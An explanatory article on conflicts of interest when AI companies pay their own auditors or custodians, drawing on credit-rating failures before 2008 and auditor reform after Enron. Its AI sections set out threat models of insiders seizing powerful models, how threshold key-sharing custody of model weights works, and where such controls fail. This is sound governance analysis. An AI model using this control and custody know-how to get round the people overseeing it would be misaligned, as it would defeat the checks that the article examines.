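# Issuer-pays conflicts when AI companies fund their own auditors and outside custodians

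## Who pays, who chooses and who can dismiss the checker

An issuer-pays conflict is a conflict of interest that arises when a company pays the person or firm that checks it. The name comes from the bond market, where the borrower who issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Companies also pay the auditors who examine their accounts. In both cases, the people who rely on the result do not pay for it.

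A similar arrangement is now forming around frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord under which each company is to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, contains no detailed standards for what to test, and names no auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company will presumably find its own auditor.

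An auditor here means someone who examines a company against stated criteria and reports the findings. An evaluator tests models or safety practices, often without an auditor's fixed criteria and legal duties. A more ambitious idea is to use custodians, outside people or firms who each hold part of the cryptographic key to a company's models and can withhold it, even from the company's leaders. If the company pays and retains the custodians, they have the same conflict of interest as the auditor, with more at stake.

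### Four powers over a checker

A company can hold four separate powers over whoever checks it. It may select, pay and dismiss the checker, and control what the checker sees and publishes. The phrase "issuer pays" draws attention to the fee. Because these powers usually come together, it is easy to blame the fee for problems caused by the other three.

Suppose a homeowner wants to sell, and a building inspector writes a report meant for buyers. If the town pays every inspector a flat fee but the owner picks one from a list, inspectors will soon notice that owners pick the lenient ones. If the town assigns inspectors by lot and the owner pays, a fixed fee due whatever the report contains does little harm, but a fee the owner can haggle over or withhold until the report looks good does a lot of harm. If the town assigns and pays the inspector but the owner can dismiss the inspector and ask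 for another, the owner can keep doing so until one overlooks the damp. Even if the owner has none of these powers, the inspector will miss a rotten beam in a locked attic, and buyers won't learn about the defects the inspector does find if only the owner receives the report.

So a reform that removes only one of these powers may leave most of the conflict in place. In AI evaluation, for example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Yet developers take part voluntarily, negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who hopes to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, even if the developer pays no fee. The same concern applies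 to embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems.

Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluation organisations, so they know these contracts first-hand but also have a stake in the demand for audits. The paper argues that payment should not depend on an audit's results, but that this rule is insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client. It lists other ways to fund audits, including payment by insurers, funds administered by a regulator and industry-wide levies, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Having an insurer pay would also not, by itself, give auditors access to anything the company withholds.

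### Threats to independence

Accountants have terms for these problems. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains an international code of ethics, which ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces for ACCA members. The board sorts the ways judgment can go wrong into categories it calls threats, four of which matter most here.

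A self-interest threat is the risk that money or another benefit sways the checker's judgment. The words "another benefit" carry weight in AI, where early access to an unreleased model can be worth more to a research group than a fee. A self-review threat is the risk that a checker must judge work or decisions of its own, as when a firm helps an AI company design its safeguards and returns a year later to test them. A familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship makes the checker too accepting. This one is hard to avoid in a small field; Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies that they might audit. An intimidation threat is the risk that pressure, including the threat of dismissal, deters the checker from acting objectively. (The code has a further category, the advocacy threat, for accountants who promote a client's position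 so far that they lose their objectivity.)

The company's four powers contribute to these threats in different ways. Paying the checker creates self-interest, the power to dismiss it creates intimidation, and selecting the same one year after year creates familiarity. The company can also use its control over access as a bribe or a warning. Self-review depends less on these powers than on what else the checker has done for the company.

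Under the IESBA code, fees that an audit client negotiates and pays create a self-interest threat and might create an intimidation threat. IESBA observes that users of financial statements generally accept this practice, and it does not conclude that clients should stop paying. It asks the auditor to judge how serious the threat is and then remove the cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. The seriousness depends on factors such as whether a regulator sets the fee, how far the client's board takes part in appointing the auditor, and how much of the auditor's income comes from that client. The code forbids contingent audit fees outright, meaning fees that depend on what the auditor finds or decides.

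Reliance on a single client may be the hardest of these problems to control in AI. The code requires an audit firm to consider an outside review once a client of public importance supplies more than 15 percent of the firm's fees for two consecutive years. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below such a threshold, because there are so few frontier companies, and they suggest that it might have to be higher.

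The code also distinguishes two kinds of independence. A checker has independence in fact, which IESBA calls "independence of mind", when it reaches its conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. It has independence in appearance when there are no circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that its integrity or objectivity had suffered. An auditor can have one without the other. A scrupulous auditor may own shares in the client and so fail the test of appearance, while an auditor with no visible ties may soften a report in the hope of a job. Rules about fees and relationships mostly govern appearances because outsiders cannot examine a state of mind. Auditors cannot fully vouch for their own minds either, since a bias towards the client may be unconscious.

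### Why lock a model away from its owner?

A custodian would guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model. *Certified Safe* (2024) explains that a developer stores the weights in what amounts to a single computer file, and that gaining access to this file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs.

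Most security advice is meant to stop thieves and careless staff. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised personnel. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights. It describes a remedy called "least privilege", which gives access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This is sensible, but the company still decides who is authorised, so a chief executive who can order the security team to grant access can bypass this control.

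Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) argues that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to very powerful AI systems and use them to seize control of a state. A chief executive might demand such access on grounds of security or productivity. The argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the paper was published, but readers who doubt the coup scenario can still accept the narrower concern that a few insiders could take a model for their own use. The paper recommends security that holds against even the most senior insiders. One measure it suggests is requiring permission from several parties before anyone can use a model that lacks its safeguards.

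The case for outside custody is that if everyone whose permission counts is an employee, the chief executive can replace those who refuse. Outside custodians are harder to replace, at least if the company cannot dismiss them.

### A three-of-five key

The usual tool is a key share, one of several pieces of a cryptographic key that are useless alone. With five custodians and a threshold of three, at least three custodians would have to combine their shares to use the key.

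1. The company encrypts the weights, so that the file is unreadable without the key.
2. A program splits the key into five shares and erases the original.
3. Each of five custodians takes one share.
4. When the company wants to open the weights, it tells every custodian who wants access and for what purpose. Each custodian decides separately.
5. If three agree, a secured machine combines their shares, rebuilds the key, unlocks the weights for the agreed use, and erases the key again.

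The company needs three of the five shares to unlock the weights, so it can still unlock them if one or two custodians refuse or lose their shares. If three refuse, only two shares remain and the weights stay locked, no matter how senior the person asking is.

A standard method, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the key as the height of a curve at x = 0. Suppose the key is 7 and the program picks the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x², where the 2 and the 3 are random. The five shares are the curve's heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can calculate its height at x = 0. With the shares 12, 23 and 40, the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points fit infinitely many such curves, each with a different height at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after division by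 a large prime, which ensures that two shares fit every possible key equally well and so tell two conspiring custodians nothing about the key.

*Shared Model Governance* makes a related proposal to split the neural network itself, rather than the key, among several parties. Security then depends on how hard it is to restore the model's performance from only some of its parameters, plus the training data or a simulator. This seems a weaker protection against the model's own developer, who is likely to have the training data.

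Who holds the shares matters as much as how many are required. If the company keeps two of the five, it needs only one outsider to agree, so the outsiders can block it only if all three refuse. If it keeps three, it can act without any outsider's agreement.

A larger practical difficulty is that key shares protect only the locked copy of a model, and a model is unlocked while people are using it. Forethought points out that technical staff frequently fine-tune models (train them further) for research, and that any such process could produce a version that departs from the original rules. If unlocked copies sit on ordinary company servers, an executive can use them without asking the custodians. Serious custody would have to extend to the hardware on which the models run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats hardware custody of weights as something that could be built,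 but cautions that it would not be a complete solution on its own.

Some of the technology for outside custody already exists. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard under which a key broker hands over the decryption key only after the receiving machine proves that it meets agreed conditions. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the model's builder sets those conditions, because the purpose is to protect the builder from its customers. Outside custodians would need a similar system that constrains the builder instead. That system would have the same weakness, because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or from one that an attacker has extracted from the chip.

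### Reporting and refusing

An auditor typically reports after the event, and the report has an effect only if someone with power, such as a board, a regulator or a customer, reads it and acts. A custodian can stop the act itself and needs only enough fellow custodians to agree.

A custodian's mistake can be harder to correct than an auditor's. A later auditor can correct a bad audit, though perhaps too late for those who relied on it. But if custodians wrongly agree to unlock a set of weights and someone copies the file, refusing later requests won't undo the copying. Custodians also have less information. An auditor spends weeks with documents and staff, whereas a custodian may see little more than a request and a stated purpose, and a dishonest request can look routine. A custodian may therefore need an auditor's information to judge which requests to refuse.

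A custodian's refusal can also backfire. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of a paper on companies that let appointed guardians override investors, gives the example of Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors announced, over the objections of its parent Unilever, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. After boycotts, lawsuits and heavy losses, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling there permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. According to the paper, guardians who answer to no one may do too much as well as too little. That is a fair objection to any custodian with a broad mandate, though it has less force against one whose only task is to refuse a few defined kinds of access.

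As of November 2026, no AI company appears to have announced that outside custodians hold keys to its weights and may refuse instructions from its leadership. Such an arrangement could exist privately or in a little-noticed clause of a security policy. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that it is hard to know how well such companies govern themselves because they have to disclose so little.

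The nearest known powers belong to governance bodies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But halting a release does not stop people inside the company from accessing the weights. At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* reports that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. According to a paper summarised by EIN Presswire, a super-majority of Anthropic's investors can dismiss the trustees.

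OpenAI's history suggests how much that last point matters. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The closest technical precedent is a small trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how they placed Anthropic's model and the institute's confidential biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that neither side could look into. Each party could approve or deny every computation the evaluation required. This let an outside body refuse an AI company, but only within one test that ran for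 under two hours. The institute gained no say over what Anthropic did with its model's weights anywhere else.

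## Credit-rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA down to D, which means the borrower is already in default. Grades of BBB− and above are called investment grade, and lower ones are called speculative, or junk. Three agencies dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites accounts that they issue about 98 percent of all ratings and collect 90 percent of the revenue. Their history offers decades of evidence on what happens when companies pay for opinions that other people rely on.

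### From subscribers to issuers

The agencies began by selling ratings to investors. In 1909 John Moody published a book that sorted most listed railroad bonds into letter grades, the first ratings of corporate securities. The grades had no legal force and rested largely on public information. But Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning investors demanded a higher return. Borrowers therefore had a reason to care about ratings long before they paid for them.

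Selling ratings to investors works only if subscribers don't share them, and a rating is only a few letters long, so it is easy to pass on. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that the agencies depended on enforcing contracts that limited sharing. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Becker and Milbourn cite an earlier observation that this switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Photocopying is a plausible cause of the switch, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

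The fees were small compared with the sums borrowed. In February 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost up to $212,500. S&P was also willing to negotiate other terms with issuers that brought it many deals.

By then ratings also had legal force. Regulators used them to decide how much capital banks and insurers had to hold, and some investors could buy only investment-grade bonds. A poor rating could raise a borrower's interest bill and shut it out of part of the market.

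### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, and during those years both agencies rated the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this period to test the effect of the fee. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Once S&P charged issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

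The sample covered corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings cut borrowing costs by roughly 10 basis points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

When issuers began paying for ratings, S&P raised them only for bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. A conflict of interest explains this pattern better than an innocent correction of ratings that had been too harsh while investors paid, because a correction would presumably have raised ratings across the board. The comparison does not, however, show that S&P became worse at predicting defaults.

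The effect was small, perhaps because companies that sell ordinary bonds have limited power over the agencies. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer that refuses the fee can't stop the agency from publishing a rating based on the issuer's public accounts. If the agencies already worked this way in the 1970s, the S&P study comes close to measuring the effect of the fee when the issuer has little other influence over the agency.

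### How a bank turned mortgages into AAA securities

Mortgage securities gave the issuer much more control. An investment bank, known as the arranger, pooled thousands of home loans and sold residential mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the borrowers' payments. The bank divided these securities into layers, or tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order.

Suppose a pool of $100 million has a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. If the loans lose $10 million, the bottom tranche loses its full $5 million and the middle one loses $5 million, a third of its value. The senior tranche loses nothing until total losses pass $20 million. A pool of risky loans could therefore support a large AAA tranche, as long as nobody had badly underestimated the losses.

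Lower-rated tranches could be hard to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) created new demand for them. These CDOs bought lower-rated tranches from many pools, combined them, and divided the result into new tranches, most of which received AAA ratings.

The second round adds safety only if the tranches in the CDO don't always fail together. Take two tranches, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and a senior CDO tranche that loses money only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is 1 percent. If the two always fail together, it is 10 percent and the CDO has added no safety. Mortgages in different cities share some risks, such as a national fall in house prices, so the true chance is somewhere between, and the rating depends heavily on the agency's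 estimate of it.

In a working paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how the agencies did the calculation. An agency simulated defaults in the pool many times to see how likely different levels of loss were. For each grade it set a tolerable probability of default, D, and then found the loss rate that the pool would exceed with only that probability:

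Pr(loss rate > scenario default rate) = D

For AAA, D is extremely small. If the pool lost 30 percent of its value in the matching scenario, roughly 70 percent of the CDO could be rated AAA, ignoring complications such as the timing of payments.

The bank arranging a CDO chose and paid the rating agency. It also had free access to the agency's software, so it could resize the tranches until the program produced the ratings it wanted. It needed those ratings because a CDO's prospectus typically made minimum ratings a condition of the sale. The bank and the agency might then discuss the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and perhaps use another agency's ratings. As Becker and Milbourn note, the bank could also prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information, since there were no public accounts for an agency to work from.

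These banks were also repeat customers. A manufacturer might sell bonds every few years, but a large arranger brought one deal after another, and an agency that offended it could lose a stream of future fees. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, called Moody's "a Triple-A factory". Moody's had given its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, or about 36 every working day.

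### Ratings above the agency's own model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a top agency frequently gave better ratings than its own model supported. This is harder to explain than ratings that were wrong because the model was wrong.

For each CDO they compared the share that the agency's model would allow to be AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. They called the difference an adjustment. In the 2009 version, Griffin and Tang report that 84 percent of the adjustments were upward, and that on average they added 12.1 percent of the CDO to the AAA tranche. The model's AAA share and the actual one had a correlation of only 0.49. (By comparison, a simple simulation that the two economists built themselves had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's model, so there was nothing very unusual about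 the model.)

The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth, it raised the AAA share by 26.8 percentage points, from the model's 42.6 percent to 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing, and the AAA share was 85.3 percent. As a result, CDOs with quite different risks had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

An analyst can legitimately adjust a model's result for factors the model ignores, such as a CDO's experienced manager or insurance. Griffin and Tang checked for these factors and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, whereas one would expect milder downgrades if the analysts had spotted hidden strengths.

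The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA, one grade lower. Griffin and Tang concluded that, given both the adjustments and this lower standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating. This gap is far larger than the fifth of a category in the S&P study, though the two studies measure different things and Griffin and Tang's covers a single agency.

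### Internal messages and mass downgrades

These figures show what the agency did but not why. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, reported on an examination of more than two million emails. Griffin and Tang remark in their working paper that the evidence of mishandling was mostly limited to a few embarrassing messages. In the best-known message, an analyst worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

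The Senate subcommittee later subpoenaed Moody's and S&P and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents from the two companies, according to its findings of fact. In one email, an S&P employee named Parisi objected to "screwing with criteria to 'get the deal'" and warned that it put the whole S&P franchise at risk, according to Computerworld's *Bank email archives thrown open in financial crash report*. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reports that other internal documents described the raters as "beholden" to the investment banks, which the raters called their clients.

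Investigators publish the most damaging messages they find, so we cannot infer from a handful of emails how often business pressure changed a rating. Parisi's email is still good evidence that such pressure was an active concern inside S&P. It also raises the standard argument for trusting a paid rater, which is that leniency will ruin its reputation.

The agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse, according to Senate findings reported by Insurance Journal (2011). In July 2007 they began cutting ratings in large numbers. S&P took action on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs in a single day. The Senate subcommittee found that Moody's and S&P eventually downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. It argued that the July downgrades, perhaps more than any other event, triggered the financial crisis.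 The underlying loans were already failing, but the sudden loss of investment-grade ratings also led investors to sell.

### How choosing among honest raters inflates ratings

Ratings can be too high on average even if no agency gives in to pressure, as the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued in a 2009 paper. The issuer usually decides which ratings to publish. If it asks several honest agencies and publishes only the most favourable rating, a practice called rating shopping, it selects the largest error in its own favour.

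Suppose three agencies rate the same security. Each makes an independent error drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

When two agencies rate the same security, the higher rating exceeds the average of the two by half the gap between them. If the agencies' errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the gap averages 2σ/√π, so the higher rating is too high by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average.

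With three agencies there are three possible pairs. The highest rating is the higher one in two of these pairs, and the middle rating is the higher one in the remaining pair. By symmetry the middle rating is correct on average. So twice the average error of the highest rating must equal 3 × 0.56σ, which makes that error

3σ/(2√π) ≈ 0.85σ.

This agrees with the general result in *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum of Three Independent Normals*.

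For example, if a security deserves 70 points on some scale and three agencies rate it with errors that have a standard deviation of 10, they might give it 64, 71 and 79, and the issuer would publish the 79. Over many such securities, the published rating would average about 78.5, even though every agency was honest and unbiased. With a standard deviation of 1, the average would be about 70.85, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

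An issuer can gain from shopping for ratings only when the agencies disagree. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias falls to 0.85σ√(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the bias that uncorrelated errors would produce. Errors that all the agencies share remain in the published rating, but the issuer can't exploit them by choosing among agencies.

This helps explain why issuers could pay for ratings from the 1970s without obvious rating inflation until the 2000s. Agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating, and Skreta and Veldkamp argue that its issuer does best to publish every rating, because the extra information reassures buyers and raises the price. Once a product is complex enough, hiding the worst ratings becomes more profitable. Issuers may then have a reason to make their products even more complex, to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

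Buyers can correct for an inflated rating if they know how many agencies the issuer consulted. In the example, a buyer who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract 8.5 points, but a buyer who thought it had consulted one would subtract nothing. Requiring issuers to disclose every rating they sought would therefore help, even if they still paid for them. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that commissions three evaluations and publishes one, and evaluators of AI models may well disagree more than bond raters do.

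But with CDOs, the main problem seems to have been catering, in which agencies change their own ratings to keep business, rather than issuers shopping among honest agencies. If shopping had been the main problem, AAA tranches with only one rating should have been riskier, since the other agency might have refused to give them a AAA. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upward when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. The figure of 0.85 is therefore best read as an illustration of what selection can do by itself, not as an estimate of how inflated CDO ratings were.

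### Bad data, wrong correlations and rules that required ratings

In January 2008 the chief executive of Moody's offered another explanation, that the information the agency received had become less complete and less truthful. Lending standards had slipped, and some borrowers and lenders committed fraud. Bad data would make a model's results too favourable, but it doesn't explain why an agency would then give ratings higher than those results supported. Analysts who distrusted their data should have adjusted ratings downward.

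A stronger rival explanation is that the agencies were wrong about default correlations. If they all underestimated how likely mortgages were to fail together, they would all have rated CDOs too highly even without a conflict of interest. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that honest error probably played some role. However, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that Moody's and S&P disagreed considerably about default correlations, and even about the quality of the same collateral, yet their AAA tranches were typically identical in size. Honest modelling based on such different assumptions should have produced tranches of different sizes.

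The models still seem to have been badly wrong. Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche in their sample would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its own rules. BBB is investment grade, but most of the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P rated AAA were later downgraded to junk. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing the conflict of interest would have lowered the ratings and left them far too optimistic, because the agencies' methods were unreliable.

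Regulation added to the demand for generous ratings, because some institutions could buy only investment-grade securities. The Senate subcommittee lists these rules among the causes of those ratings, along with the pursuit of market share, pressure from banks, poor models and too few staff. Investors bound by these rules may want a high rating as much as the issuer does, because it lets them buy a riskier bond with a better return.

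Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found evidence of a conflict of interest at Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors. It tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would help clients get around capital requirements. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises another study, in which the positions of an agency's investor clients appeared to bias its ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Both findings are preliminary, but they suggest that charging investors instead of issuers would replace one conflict with another, at least while regulations depend on the ratings.

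### Why reputation gave only weak protection

Executives at the agencies argued that leniency would hurt their business, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors didn't trust. The argument is reasonable, and it should hold when the extra profit from an inflated rating, g, is less than p × V, where p is the probability that investors catch the inflated rating and V is the future profit the agency would lose if they did.

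Suppose an agency can earn $1 million by inflating a rating, with a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million in future profit. The expected loss is $2 million, so the agency does better to be honest. If new competitors reduce its future profit to $8 million, the expected loss drops to $0.8 million and the agency does better to inflate the rating. More competition, which regulators often recommend, can therefore make a paid checker less reliable.

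Becker and Milbourn tested this idea using Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. They used these differences to measure how ratings from S&P and Moody's changed as competition increased, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

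Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was at the 75th.

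Becker and Milbourn tested the objection that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict. They found that accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. To address similar concerns, they also repeated the analysis using market shares forecast from Fitch's position in 1995. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of competition on corporate ratings is still in dispute.

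Becker and Milbourn did not study mortgage securities, where Fitch was already a substantial competitor. There are other reasons to expect reputation to be a weak constraint in that market. The boom made the immediate profit from a lenient rating large compared with what an agency might earn later. Losses could take years to appear, and by then the people who approved the ratings might have changed jobs. And when all the large agencies fail together, investors have few alternatives. According to the Senate report, the three large agencies still accounted for about 98 percent of ratings in 2011, after the most damaging failure in their history.

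### Attempts at reform

In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed taking the choice of rating agency away from the issuer. Under his amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, a board under the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating. The Senate passed the amendment, but the final Act replaced it with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea. SEC staff published the study in December 2012, but the SEC did not create an assignment system.

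The proposal was well aimed, because much of the trouble with CDOs came from the bank's freedom to take its business to another agency. An agency that gets its next assignment from a board has less reason to please the bank. Much would have depended on whether the issuer could still buy a second, friendlier rating, whether the board rewarded accuracy, and other details. There has been no clear test in any country's bond market, though researchers have tried random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

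The European Union chose rotation, a rule more familiar from company auditing, which makes a client change its checker after a set period. Its 2013 regulation generally requires issuers to change agency after four years, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securities, such as CDOs of mortgage tranches. Rotation shortens cosy relationships and limits how much future income one client can promise. But the issuer still chooses the next agency, so an agency that wants new clients gains little from a reputation for strictness.

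S&P agreed in 2015 to pay more than $1 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its ratings before the crisis. Moody's reached a similar settlement in 2017 for more than $800 million. Moody's payment was well under half of its 2007 revenue, which Becker and Milbourn put at $2.26 billion, and came about a decade after the ratings. A penalty that small and that late probably does little to deter an analyst who is trying to close a deal.

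Issuers appear to still pay the large agencies in 2026. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends this arrangement, arguing that it gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings would. It notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This is fair evidence that the ratings were not worthless, but ratings can rank securities correctly and still all be too high. An investor who is allowed to buy only AAA bonds needs to know how safe those bonds are, not just that they are safer than BBB bonds.

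## Company auditors since Enron: independence rules and mandatory rotation

In 2000 the energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. The scandal led to many of the rules that now govern auditors.

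Unlike a credit rating, an audit is compulsory. US law requires every listed company to hire an outside firm, at its own expense, to report whether its accounts follow accepted accounting rules. Lawmakers have therefore spent two decades trying to make auditors independent of the companies that have to pay them.

### Andersen's two jobs at Enron

Andersen audited Enron's accounts, did much of its internal auditing, and helped design its most complicated deals. Enron called this "an integrated audit". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), most directors saw this closeness as an advantage, and none worried that Andersen might be auditing its own work.

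Enron presented the deals known as the Raptors as hedges against losses on its investments, but they were backed by Enron's own stock. Andersen, its auditor, advised on the deals at every stage and billed about $1.3 million. In 2001 Andersen decided that the accounting method it had recommended broke the rules, and the correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. An auditor that had not helped design the deals would have had less to lose by objecting in 2000.

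Enron's management also had some say over which Andersen staff checked the company. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Directors told the subcommittee that they hadn't known about this. The board's audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but its long-serving chairman, Robert Jaedicke, rarely had any contact with Andersen outside official meetings, and none of the other members whom the staff interviewed had contacted the firm about Enron outside those meetings. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no and added that "they would not last very long if they did that".

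None of this proves that the fees changed Andersen's opinion. In January 2002 Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was too little information to say. He described the auditor's dilemma: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." But an auditor who agrees to everything, he added, could end up in jail.

Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients, yet it brought in well under 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. Losing Enron would have hurt the firm far less than keeping it did. But *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) points out that the career of a partner who runs an account can depend heavily on that one client, even when the firm's survival doesn't. Andersen had an internal standards group to hold its auditors to account,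 but top management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 107-204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It moved control of the auditor from the company's managers to the audit committee, whose members are directors and may not accept consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles disagreements between the auditor and managers over the accounts. The company must pay the amount the committee sets.

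The Act also bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the internal audit. Andersen therefore could not have done both of its jobs at Enron under the new law. Other services, such as tax advice, remain legal if the audit committee approves them in advance. Moore and colleagues complain that press coverage overlooked this gap and a clause that lets the regulator grant exemptions case by case.

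A third rule deals with auditors who hope to work for the client. If someone who took part in a company's audit becomes its chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer within a year, the audit firm can't carry out the next audit. The rule covers only those four posts and their equivalents, so a company can still hire one of its auditors as deputy finance director at once and keep its audit firm.

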